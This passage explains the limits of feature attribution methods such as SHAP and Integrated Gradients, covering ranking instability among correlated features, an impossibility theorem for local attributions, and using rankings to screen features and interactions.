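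One response is to report the range of a feature's importance across accurate models. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes several methods that do this. Another is to average importance across models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of strongly correlated features can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. If two such features are interchangeable in the data, some accurate models favor one and some favor the other, so a ranking that reflects each model must change between them unless it reports a tie. Averaging SHAP importance over at least 25 retrained models makes the ranking much more stable, but the average may not describe any of those models.

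### An impossibility theorem for single attributions

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a different limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline output.
- Linearity: in an additive model, a feature gets the score that its own curve would get alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as proving that the two properties cannot coexist, which is wrong.

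The theorem concerns small changes to one feature from its current value. One feature with a curved effect is enough to show the problem. The models x and 3x − 2x² both return 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 in both. But at x = 1, a small increase in x raises the first output and lowers the second, so an applicant who wanted a higher output would need to change x in opposite directions for the two models.

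Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two local behaviors a user might want to tell apart, so in the worst case a test based on the attribution is no better than guessing. The theorem has two main conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, with part of the baseline distribution outside that neighborhood. The class of possible models must also be rich enough that a model's behavior outside the neighborhood can vary freely, as it can for ReLU networks of moderate size.

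A worst case could be rare in practice, so they also looked at averages. For a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

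A user still has several options under the theorem. Attributions recover the behavior of a linear model exactly, and a gradient gives the effect of a sufficiently small change. The user can also query the model directly. Suppose a model's slope never exceeds 1, and the user wants to know whether moving one feature by 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. By the paper's formula, five random queries detect such a sensitivity at least 92% of the time. Detecting it when ten features move together takes roughly 20,000 queries. The theorem covers only the attribution at one input, so a user may still learn from a plot of many attributions, which can separate curves from interactions.

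### Rankings as a screen

Rankings are more useful for deciding which features to test next. When Oh replaced the top-ranked features in wine predictions with background values, the predicted probability fell by an average of 0.155 with a SHAP ranking and 0.097 with a random one. This is compatible with the near-random results of Bilodeau and colleagues, because they moved features only a short distance, whereas Oh made the same kind of replacement that SHAP averages over.

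Screening also saves a lot of computation. Oh hid five interacting pairs among up to 200 features and ranked the features by the average absolute size of their interaction effects. The top 12 always included all ten interacting features. With 50 features, scoring only the 66 pairs among those 12 took 4 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for all 1,225 pairs, and found as many of the true pairs.

However, that screen ranked features by interaction effects, and an ordinary ranking can miss some of these effects. In the model x1 − 2·x1·x2, at (1, 1) and with a baseline of zero, x1 has a standalone effect of 1 and an in-context effect of −1. Its Shapley value is their average, zero, so a ranking for this prediction would put x1 last. Averaging absolute scores over many predictions makes such a miss less likely. If the features are independent, a feature whose Shapley value is zero at every input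 has no effect on the model.

Near-duplicate features need separate treatment. Oh's method labeled a near-copy of another feature inactive in 72% of XGBoost's predictions. An analyst studying that model can reasonably drop the copy, but one studying the data should keep both features for the next round of tests, since a retrained model might rely on the copy instead.
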